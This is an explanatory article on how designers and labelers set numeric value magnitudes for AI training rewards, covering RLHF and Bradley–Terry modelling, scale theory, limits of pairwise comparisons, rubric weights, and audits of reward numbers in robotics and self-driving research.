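# Eliciting Reliable Numeric Value Judgments from People for AI Rewards and Preference Data

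## What a value magnitude is and where AI training needs one

A value magnitude is a number for how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot knows that a late parcel is bad and a collision is worse. The robot needs more than that ranking, because many of its routes trade a little lateness against a little risk. For example, a shortcut might prevent one late parcel but carry a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision. If the designer scores a late parcel at −1 and a collision at −500, the expected loss from a collision is half a point, which is less than the one point lost to a late parcel, so the robot should take the shortcut. If she scores a collision at −2,000, the expected loss is two points, and the robot should go the long way round. Both sets of scores rank the outcomes identically, but they differ in how many late parcels are as bad as one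 collision, and few people have ever had a reason to work that out.

An indifference point is the quantity or probability at which a person or a scoring rule ranks two options equally. One example is the number of late parcels that would be as bad as one collision.

The designer has to settle the matter because of how the robot learns. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behavior, receives a numeric reward from a rule called the reward function, and adjusts itself to collect more. Training raises the average total reward over many runs, so it uses the exact numbers the designer writes down, including the ones she gave no thought to.

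### How comparisons become a reward

Nobody knows how to write a reward function for a kind tone or a clear explanation. For language models, developers therefore often learn the reward from people, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The procedure, as Lambert sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions.
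2. Labelers, the people who compare or rate outputs, choose between answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores.

The labeler in step 2 makes an ordinal judgment: A is better than B. Step 3 needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler picks one answer over the other:

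P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the difference is 2 and the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or about 88%. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. Training starts with the labelers' choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

The reward differences that a model learns from comparisons alone reflect how consistently labelers preferred one answer to another, so they are not value magnitudes. For example, almost any labeler will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, so the fitted gap may be large even though the mistake matters little. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that comparisons alone can even be insufficient to identify the model that people would like best.

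### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The conclusions we can draw from a set of numbers depend on which changes would leave the numbers equally valid. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by these changes. Suppose the robot's designer scores badness as 0 for a delivery where nothing goes wrong, 1 for a late parcel, 3 for a lost parcel and 9 for a collision. The table shows three claims someone might draw from her scores, and whether each still holds when the scores change.

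| Change to the scores | Late, lost, collision | "A collision is worst" | "Lost to collision is three times the step from late to lost" | "Lost is three times as bad as late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 9 | true | true | true |
| Double them | 2, 6, 18 | true | true | true |
| Double them and add 10 | 12, 16, 28 | true | true | false |
| Keep only the order | 1, 2, 100 | true | false | false |

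On an ordinal scale, all four rows record the same judgment equally well, so only the first claim is meaningful, and medians can be used but not averages. On an interval scale, the first three rows are interchangeable. Differences and averages make sense, but ratios of the scores themselves do not. For example, 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale has a true zero and allows only the doubling, so all three claims hold.

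A cardinal judgment is one in which the differences between values are meaningful, which requires at least an interval scale. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* explains that, for a reward, a gain of 5 must be worth exactly five gains of 1. An ordinary 1-to-5 rating doesn't guarantee this.

The difference between the order of values and their magnitude matters when values are averaged, and reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers a 50-50 chance of outcomes with ordinal scores 2 and 4, and another offers a 50-50 chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

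Stevens thought most scales that psychologists use are ordinal, but he tolerated people breaking his rules by averaging them. He granted that this often leads to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories as a guide to which statistics a computer package should permit. That dispute is about data analysis, and it does not justify a reward with arbitrary gaps, because the gaps in a reward determine what the robot does.

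The classic way to obtain a cardinal scale from a person uses gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer her a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5. Both scales fit her answer equally well, because it only fixes Bangkok's position between the endpoints. More generally, multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant changes the expected utility of every lottery in the same way, so her choices between lotteries stay the same. We can therefore choose the zero and unit of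 an expected-utility scale freely.

The delivery robot's exchange rate stays the same when the zero or the unit changes. "One collision is as bad as 500 late parcels" gives the ratio of two differences, each measured from an uneventful delivery, and such a ratio doesn't depend on either choice. It assumes that lateness adds up, so that the five-hundredth late parcel counts as much as the first. A designer is free to change the zero and the unit of the total for a whole run, but adding a constant to the reward at every time step changes the problem, because longer runs then collect more of it.

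The method has two limits. First, one person's units have no fixed relation to another's. According to the encyclopedia, two people with identical preferences over every lottery may still differ in how much they care, so pooling their numbers needs a further assumption. Second, the method assumes that preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, thinks that essentially none of these conditions hold for labelers, whose preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. It therefore makes sense to check an indifference point by asking again in another way.

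### Reliability, validity and agreement

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a person gives the same answer when asked the same question later. Validity is the degree to which the answer measures what the question is meant to measure. Answers can be reliable without being valid. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her ratings may repeat almost perfectly but would still mislead a developer who wanted to know which answers give emotional support.

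Whether labelers agree with each other is a separate question from whether each labeler is consistent over time. Two labelers who disagree about an answer may each hold a steady view, in which case they will disagree the same way next month, or both may be guessing. One round of labels looks the same in either case, and only repeating the question can distinguish them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a developer facing real differences in values might personalize the model, whereas labels with no preference behind them should be given less weight or dropped. Even broad agreement doesn't establish that labels are valid, since labelers can share a bias. Lambert lists a preference for longer answers among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

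Studies of consistency report a few standard statistics. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so a labeler who adds 20 points to every rating the second time still gets a 1. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the things being rated rather than from the raters or the occasion. Its "absolute agreement" version counts that 20-point shift as error. Cohen's kappa applies to categories and divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement and the observed agreement is 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

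### Where people still supply magnitudes in 2026

Robot navigation relies heavily on **hand-written rewards**. All the work surveyed in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) includes a penalty for collisions, a reward for arriving and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to people. In each case, someone had to decide how large these rewards and penalties should be relative to each other.

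The results look strange if one reads them as values. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) gives its robot +1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for hitting a human and −0.05 for hitting an obstacle. If we ignore the smaller terms and any discounting, and assume that a collision ends the run, a gamble with a one-in-three chance of reaching the goal and a two-in-three chance of hitting a person scores zero, the same as standing still. Researchers have used this sort of arithmetic to audit rewards for self-driving cars. It is hard to believe that anyone on the team would find that gamble acceptable, and in the first set of simulated tests, the three versions of the trained robot hit a person in at most 0.3% of runs. The robot can probably reach its goal without hitting anybody most of the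 time, so the relative size of the two rewards seldom matters, though it would in a crowd with no clear path.

Other designers openly choose numbers for their effect on learning. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) sets +100 for completing a maze and only −0.5 for touching a wall, because a harsher penalty makes the robot avoid walls altogether and never learn to pass through gaps, while a milder one lets it slide along them. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), the penalty for a collision is 4 points with a wall, 3 with a pedestrian and 2 with another obstacle. The team chose these coefficients by trial and error, judging them by the success rate in simulation. Such numbers may work well for training, but they aren't evidence that bumping into a wall is worse than bumping into a person. Lambert's lecture makes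 the general point that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although they are different kinds of thing.

Sometimes the designer does intend the number to express a priority. The companion robot in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loses 200 points when it comes too near an obstacle and earns at most 50 for staying close to its human. The stated aim is for safety to strictly override everything else. A finite penalty cannot quite do that, because it only sets an exchange rate, in which four maximum rewards for staying close cancel one violation.

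**Points on rubrics.** A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, and since about 2025 developers have used them as rewards for tasks that no program can check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula, which multiplies the answer's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adds up the results. The weights are value magnitudes. An answer that meets a 7-point and a 3-point criterion gets the same reward as one that meets a single 10-point criterion, whatever the criteria are about. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one weakness of adding up points.

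The clearest examples of people setting such points come from medical benchmarks, which test models rather than train them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians write criteria, each worth a nonzero number of points from −10 to +10. *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, uses the same range and instructs rubric designers to make the points reflect each item's importance. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent rationale for weighting one element above another. *GAPS* is promoting a rival benchmark, but the criticism is fair. A physician may be sure that a warning about chest pain matters more than a polite tone, yet have no particular reason to give it 8 points rather than 6.

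In training, a language model often sets the weights. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the experiments used the labels Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall instead of finer numbers. Labels are easier to choose, but someone still has to turn each one into a number to compute a weighted sum. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) estimates its weights from AI rankings, and notes that weights can also be specified directly or derived from human preferences.

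**Strength-of-preference labels.** On many labeling forms, people rate how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert shows a 5-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an 8-point scale from early work on Anthropic's Claude models that allows no tie. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only which answer was preferred.

Meta's Llama 2 is an exception. Its developers subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the Bradley–Terry formula, and the margin was larger when the labeler had reported a stronger preference. In Lambert's illustration, the winner is rated 5 and the loser 2, which gives a margin of 3. Suppose the reward model currently scores the winner 2 points above the loser. Without the margin, the labeler's choice gets a probability of 88%, so training would change the scores little. With the margin, the effective difference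 is −1 and the probability is 27%, so training pushes the scores much further apart. Using the rating gap as the margin treats a three-step gap as three times a one-step gap, which is the interval-scale assumption again. The developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as they scaled up. That result concerns only one way of using the labels, so it doesn't show whether they held usable magnitudes.

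**Severity ratings of harm.** Labelers give these magnitudes directly, on a 100-point scale in the ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyze. A developer who averages such ratings assumes that a 20-point difference represents the same amount of harm anywhere on the scale and for every labeler. Ghafouri and colleagues also list harmfulness among the judgments for which people may have no settled view beforehand and form one while answering.

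## Theory: what comparisons can and cannot reveal about magnitudes

Most preference data consist of comparisons, so it matters how much they reveal about magnitudes. Whitfill and Slocum's *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no training algorithm will always pick the model a developer likes best if its only data are judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. This holds however many judgments the algorithm receives.

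### Two people, one dataset

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The first prompt is a history question, and the second asks for a condolence letter. Model 1 gets the history right but writes a stiff letter, while Model 2 makes a factual error but writes a warm letter. Anna and Ben are two possible developers. Both prefer the correct answer to the wrong one and the warm letter to the stiff one, but they differ in how much they care about each improvement.

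| | Gain from the correct answer | Gain from the warm letter | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 2 | Model 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | Model 2 |

Anna and Ben give identical comparisons, so an algorithm that uses only those comparisons must return the same model for both. Model 1 fails Ben, and Model 2 fails Anna. Repeating the same questions any number of times wouldn't help, and an algorithm that chose by coin flip would fail each of them half the time.

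The difficulty arises because neither model is best on both prompts. If training could produce a model with the correct answer and the warm letter, both developers would choose it and the order would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training does involve trade-offs. They trained a model with direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Overall loss on 100 validation examples fell, but loss on 27% of them ended higher than it started. Some of those examples may be mislabeled, so 27% is not a clean measure of how often training worsens results on one prompt while improving them on another. Still, it would be surprising if a model of fixed size never had to make such trade-offs.

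The theorem is a worst-case result. It rules out an algorithm that succeeds for every possible developer and every set of models, but comparisons might still lead to the right model most of the time.

A companion theorem shows that a change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve someone's preferences over models only if it multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number, adds a constant to every response to a given prompt, or does both. The constant can differ between prompts. In the example, adding 100 to both history answers adds 100 to both models' scores, since each model has to answer the question. Tripling only the letters' values would turn Anna's 2 into a 6 and reverse her choice.

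The developer therefore needs people to provide the relative size of the gaps on different prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero for each prompt, and warns against reading its raw scores as absolute utilities. By the companion theorem, the arbitrary zero does not harm the choice between models, but a scale that varies from prompt to prompt does.

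### Reading magnitude from mistakes

The theorem treats each comparison as a fixed verdict. In practice labelers vary, and the Bradley–Terry model uses the variation to infer sizes. Solving its formula for the score difference gives

score difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of choices that go to the better response. A share of 73% gives a difference of about 1, 88% gives 2, 99% gives 4.6 and 99.9% gives 6.9.

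*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how much labelers' mistakes reveal about rewards when people compare stretches of an agent's behavior. If the labeler never makes a mistake, even unlimited comparisons may reveal little more than the order of the rewards. If the labeler makes mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula prescribes, unlimited comparisons determine the reward completely, except for events that cannot happen. These mistakes are informative because they become more common as two options get closer in value, so their rate measures the distance between the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of error lack this property.

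Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. Each response has a fixed true value, each labeler adds a personal bias, and the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal distribution gives an older model by Thurstone, which infers different magnitudes from the same choices. The value gap for a pair where 99.9% of choices favor one response is 6.3 times the gap for a pair where 75% do under Bradley–Terry, but 4.6 times under Thurstone's model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a third possibility, due to Luce, in which people state a preference only if the gap exceeds a threshold called the just noticeable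 difference. Above that threshold everyone chooses the same way, so the percentage doesn't show how large the gap is.

The assumption of equal spread causes more trouble than the exact shape of the curve, as an example from Whitfill and Slocum shows. Nearly everyone will choose accurate health information over dangerous medical advice, and nearly everyone will choose a clean answer over one with an obvious spelling error. If the share is 99% for each pair, Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements 4.6 points, so a model trained on those scores is rewarded no more for the medical fix than for the spelling fix. If the medical error is subtle and only 80% of labelers catch it, its gap shrinks to 1.4 points, less than a third of the spelling gap. The share measures how easily people can tell which response is better, not necessarily how much the difference matters.

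Whitfill and Slocum add a statistical argument. They asked labelers how much they would pay for the better response, and the amounts didn't follow the logistic shape that Whitfill and Slocum say Bradley–Terry implies. This evidence is weaker because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic errors in judging any given pair but doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

Real preference data rarely repeat a comparison. With a single label per pair, the chosen response's observed share is always 100%, and the formula gives an infinite gap. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains that fitting such labels without restraint could push the differences toward infinity. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that tends to give similar responses similar scores, so it pools evidence across pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a spelling error,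 and labelers pick the clean response in 990 of them. The network can learn a gap of about 4.6 points for spelling errors, although no pair appears twice.

Sun and colleagues contrast reward data with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. They prove that pooling labels across pairs can still recover the true reward differences, given enough data, a smooth enough reward and the Bradley–Terry error assumptions, so having only one label per pair does not by itself prevent this. But pooling recovers only the choice shares, so the problem with the spelling error remains. Estimates of large gaps are also sensitive to a few labels. The difference between a 99% and a 99.9% share is nine labels in 1,000, which move the score by 2.3 points.

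### How far the objections reach

Kaufmann and colleagues partly defend the standard method. In simulations with known true values, they measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned gaps. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training reached about 0.5, where 0 would mean it had learned nothing about size. It did so even when the simulated labelers never made a mistake, which seems to contradict the theorem. The likely explanation is that every simulated item's value came from a single function of the same 20 numeric attributes, whereas the theorem allows any pattern of values across prompts.

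Shared attributes help because some comparisons trade one attribute against another. If values are a weighted sum and someone picks a response that is one unit more accurate but three units less warm, a unit of accuracy must be worth more to her than three units of warmth. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) proves that passively collected comparisons often fail to determine these weights, even when every answer is error-free, but that an algorithm can learn them efficiently if it selects the questions. The approach also assumes that a unit of warmth is worth the same in a condolence letter as in an answer about taxes. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if labelers compare only poems with poems and code with code, the data give no basis for comparing values across the two.

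Magnitudes are unnecessary for some purposes. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward used to pick the best response only has to rank responses correctly. This applies to a common procedure in which a model writes ten answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, but not to Anna's choice between two models. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that most of the data sources they study are good enough for finding an agent's best behavior in a fixed environment. Error-free comparisons are not, because knowing the order of outcomes is insufficient when outcomes are uncertain.

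Sun and colleagues also propose that labelers compare responses to different prompts. The responses in such pairs differ more in value on average, so labelers should make fewer mistakes. But knowing only the order of the responses would still not solve Anna's problem. Suppose the two history answers are worth 10 and 5 and the two letters are worth 3 and 1. If the history answers were instead worth 10 and 9 and the letters 8 and 1, all four responses would stay in the same order, but the larger gap would be between the letters instead of the history answers.

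The theorem concerns one developer's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that pooling many users causes a further loss, even if every user follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Suppose 70 users slightly prefer A, with a gap of 1, and 30 users strongly prefer B, with a gap of 5. The first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks B 99.3% of the time, so A wins 51% of all comparisons. Yet the total gain from B is 150, against 70 from A. The strong preferences count for too little because a choice share cannot exceed 100%.

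When each user gives only one comparison, no method can avoid this kind of loss in every case. Gölz and colleagues show that if the largest possible gap is 5, as in the example, every method has a worst case in which the best option has at least 2.5 times the average utility the method achieves. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a related result, that pairwise choices from a mixed group of labelers cannot identify the distribution of preferences in the group, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

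### Ordinal questions that do recover magnitudes

The theorem covers comparisons between responses to a single prompt. When people compare richer alternatives, their answers can reveal magnitudes, even if each answer is still just a choice of one over the other.

Comparisons between bundles of outcomes can reveal how much more one outcome matters than another. We could ask Anna and Ben whether they would rather have the correct history answer with the stiff letter or the wrong answer with the warm letter, and their different answers would let an algorithm tell them apart. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) studies such questions for software that makes many separate decisions, such as recognizing objects by the road. Comparing two labels for the same object cannot reveal whether misreading a stop sign is worse than misreading a postbox, but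 comparing decisions about several objects at once can. If someone would rather get one stop sign right than seven postboxes, but would rather get eight postboxes right than the stop sign, then the stop sign matters between seven and eight times as much to them as a postbox.

Bhatia and colleagues prove that when each question covers a bundle of k cases, the part of the error due to not knowing the values shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The proof assumes that values add up across cases. They also warn that larger bundles are harder to judge and may draw noisier or more biased answers. The delivery robot's exchange rate of 500 late parcels to one collision involves such a bundle, and 500 late parcels are hard to picture.

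A gamble can use probabilities in place of large quantities, as in the holiday example. This method relies on the continuity axiom: if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y for certain. Let X be the correct answer with the warm letter, Y the correct answer with the stiff letter, and Z the wrong answer with the stiff letter. Anna values these at 7, 5 and 0, but we can see only her choices.

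1. We offer her Y for certain or a 50% chance of X, with Z otherwise. The gamble is worth 3.5 to her, so she takes Y.
2. We raise the chance of X to 75%. The gamble is now worth 5.25, so she takes it.
3. We try 62.5%, halfway between the two. The gamble is worth about 4.4, so she takes Y.
4. We keep halving the remaining range. After ten questions it is about 0.1 percentage points wide and contains 71.4%, which is 5/7.

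The correct answer therefore accounts for 5/7 of the distance from Z to X and the warm letter for the remaining 2/7, a ratio of 2.5, as in the table. Ben would switch at 2/7, or about 29%, so the first question is enough to distinguish him from Anna.

Attributing the remaining 2/7 to the letter assumes that the two gains can be added. Whitfill and Slocum show that this follows if preferences over models are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two alternatives, with the same probability, doesn't change which one is better. For agents that act over time, Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles determine the reward except for its unit and some changes that don't affect those preferences.

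This method needs correct answers to difficult questions, although it doesn't infer size from the rate of mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that recovering someone's preferences exactly requires choices arbitrarily close to the point where she would switch, and those are probably the hardest ones to make. A mistake at step 1 would send the search into the wrong half of the range. The continuity assumption also rules out absolute priorities. A designer who wouldn't accept even a tiny chance of a collision in exchange for punctual parcels has no indifference point.

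A labeler can also compare two gaps in value directly, for example by judging whether the step from the wrong answer to the correct one is bigger than the step from the stiff letter to the warm one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ordering of such gaps determines the values except for the choice of zero and unit. Comparing gaps can identify an outcome exactly halfway in value between two others, then the halfway points of the two halves, and so on, until the outcomes mark off equal steps. This requires many intermediate outcomes. With only three improvements to rank, gaps of 5, 4 and 3 have the same order as gaps of 10, 4 and 3, but the two smaller improvements together outweigh the largest only in the first case.

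*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a labeling procedure called a distinguishability query, first presented at a workshop in 2024. The labeler looks at two pairs of behaviors, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then says which behavior in that pair they prefer, skipping the harder comparison. The algorithm treats the easier pair as the one with the larger difference in value. On tasks in which robots learn to move or to handle objects, this method learned faster than earlier ones.

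An easy comparison does not always mean a strong preference. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) distinguishes which option someone prefers, how intensely she prefers it and how easy she finds the comparison, and then represents ease by the absolute difference in utility. But a labeler will probably find a spelling error easier to spot than a subtle medical error, so a query about distinguishability would rank the spelling error as the larger difference without asking which error matters more. Ease and importance probably go together more often in robot control, where one clip might show a robot walking and the other a robot falling over. Asking which difference matters more would avoid the problem, but that question is harder to answer.

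The same doubt applies to response times, which Kaufmann and colleagues use as a signal of strength, assuming that people decide faster when they care more. Their method ranks times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one labeler, because some people are slower than others. In the error-free simulation, the method raised the correlation with the true gaps from 0.53 to 0.67. But the simulation generated the response times from the true gaps, so it could not test whether real people's times reflect importance.

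### What the proofs take for granted

All these methods assume that a person has a stable value to report and that any errors follow a known pattern. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people answer, and that real people are unlikely to fit such a model perfectly. Some people may have no consistent values to recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that preferences become circular when a different attribute dominates each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences.

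The theory does provide a test. If Anna really values the correct answer 2.5 times as much as the warm letter, then bundles, gambles and comparisons of gaps should all give a ratio near 2.5, both now and next month. If they instead gave 2.5, 6 and 1.1, her answers within each kind of question might still be consistent, and no theorem could determine which ratio to train on.

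## Surveys and audits of how designers set reward numbers

Few designers of reward functions ask anyone about bundles, gambles or gaps. They usually set the numbers by trial and error, in a loop:

1. Write a reward function, for example +1 for a delivery and −10 for a collision.
2. Train an agent on it.
3. Watch what the agent does, or measure its behavior some other way, such as by the share of parcels delivered.
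4. Change the numbers to correct whatever went wrong, and train again.
5. Stop when the behavior looks good enough.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The sample is too small to estimate the share precisely, but the practice is common enough to have a joke name, "graduate student descent", which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions in a footnote.

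Language models can now run most of the loop. In a system called Eureka, a language model writes several reward functions, a simulated robot trains on each, and the model revises the most successful one. *A Bird's-Eye View* describes a round in which the robot had to press a button, where the best of eight reward functions led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none. Later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, so Eureka sets the relative sizes of rewards and penalties without anyone judging how much each outcome matters. Like the robotic guide dog's collision penalties, the resulting numbers may work well in training and still be poor evidence of what the designer values.

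### An audit of self-driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough check of published reward numbers. It reviewed 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 that used reinforcement learning for driving, and examined ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and training problem, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers. The eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had all used trial and error.

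Knox and colleagues first checked whether each paper's reward function gives a higher total to a car that stays parked or to one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those the car that crashed scored higher.

The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per meter of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane entirely and 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, a car that is wrecked at the halfway mark scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

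One of the seven papers was about a racing video game, where ranking a crash above staying parked does no harm. The totals also depend on assumptions about speed and route length, and they omit the discounting of later rewards that most of the papers used in training. But a gap of 501 points is large enough to tolerate a lot of error in the totals.

### From reward numbers to kilometers per crash

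The other two reward functions put the parked car above the crash, so the order alone couldn't reveal a problem. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an indifference point, using the same kind of gamble as in the holiday example. Let S be the total for a successful trip, P the total for staying parked and C the total for the trip that crashes halfway. If p is the chance of success at which driving and parking score equally, then

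P = pS + (1 − p)C

and solving for p gives

p = (P − C) / (S − C)

In their worked example, a crash scores −10, parking −5 and success +10. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of success is p = 5/20 = 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes.

To convert this into a distance, note that there are p / (1 − p) successful trips for each crash, and that the crashed trip itself covers half the route:

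km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

On a 1 km route, the example gives a break-even rate of one crash every (1/3 + 1/2) × 1 = 0.83 km. A car that crashes less often earns more reward by driving than by staying parked.

The results for the two reward functions that passed the first test were 0.11 and 1.02 km per crash. The better one, from a system called LeTS-Drive, subtracts about 2,300 points for a collision at the car's average speed. A successful trip loses 31 points for time and braking, and staying parked until time runs out loses 120. Compared with parking, a successful trip is therefore 89 points better and a crash is about 2,220 points worse, so 25 successful trips make up for one crash. Each trip is only 40 meters long, so 25 of them cover just one kilometer.

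For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the crash rate of that age group by a general figure for the added risk from alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

A designer can also use the formula in reverse, starting with an acceptable crash rate. Suppose parking scores 0, success scores +1, trips are 10 km long and one crash per million kilometers is tolerable. A million kilometers is 100,000 trip lengths. The crashed trip covers half of one, which leaves 99,999.5 successful trips per crash, so p / (1 − p) must be 99,999.5. With P = 0 and S = 1, the first equation becomes C = −p / (1 − p), so the crash must score about −100,000. The paper behind the 0.11 km figure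 also used +1 for success, but its collision penalty was 10.

Few people would choose −100,000 if they asked themselves how bad a crash feels on a scale where a completed trip is worth 1. A tolerable number of crashes per million kilometers is easier to discuss and to compare with human driving. The penalty that matches a given crash rate still depends on trip length, because this reward gives the same value to any completed trip. If trips were 1 km long, a penalty of −100,000 would allow a crash every 100,000 km.

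### The case against large penalties

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty small. A car that has barely started learning crashes constantly, so if each crash subtracts 100,000 points, it scores higher by staying parked. The algorithm then learns to keep it parked, and the car never gets the practice it needs. The bipedal robot that avoided walls under a harsh penalty had a similar problem.

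Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. A single number cannot both help the car learn and reflect the harm done by a crash throughout training, because the most helpful penalty changes with the car's driving ability while the harm stays the same. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help the algorithm learn it.

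This is a good answer in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it in their audit. They leave it to future work to show that cars can learn from a properly strict reward.

Most of the researchers judged their trained cars by measures other than these rewards, and the cars drove in simulators or research projects, so the rewards don't show that the researchers thought a crash every kilometer was acceptable. The audit doesn't cover the rewards that companies use in vehicles on public roads, because those are rarely published. For future rewards, Knox and colleagues suggest giving every outcome a monetary value, which is one of several structured alternatives to tuning.

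### Thirty experts and a simple task

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward for a small task with a known right answer, because an audit of finished rewards cannot show where the designers went wrong. In the task, an agent is on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

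Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. From the start, they could have correctly given 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the algorithms on offer could learn from those rewards. Yet 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for other things, such as thirst.

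Booth and colleagues then calculated the best possible behavior under each submitted reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behavior. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed in at least one layout and so did not encode the task.

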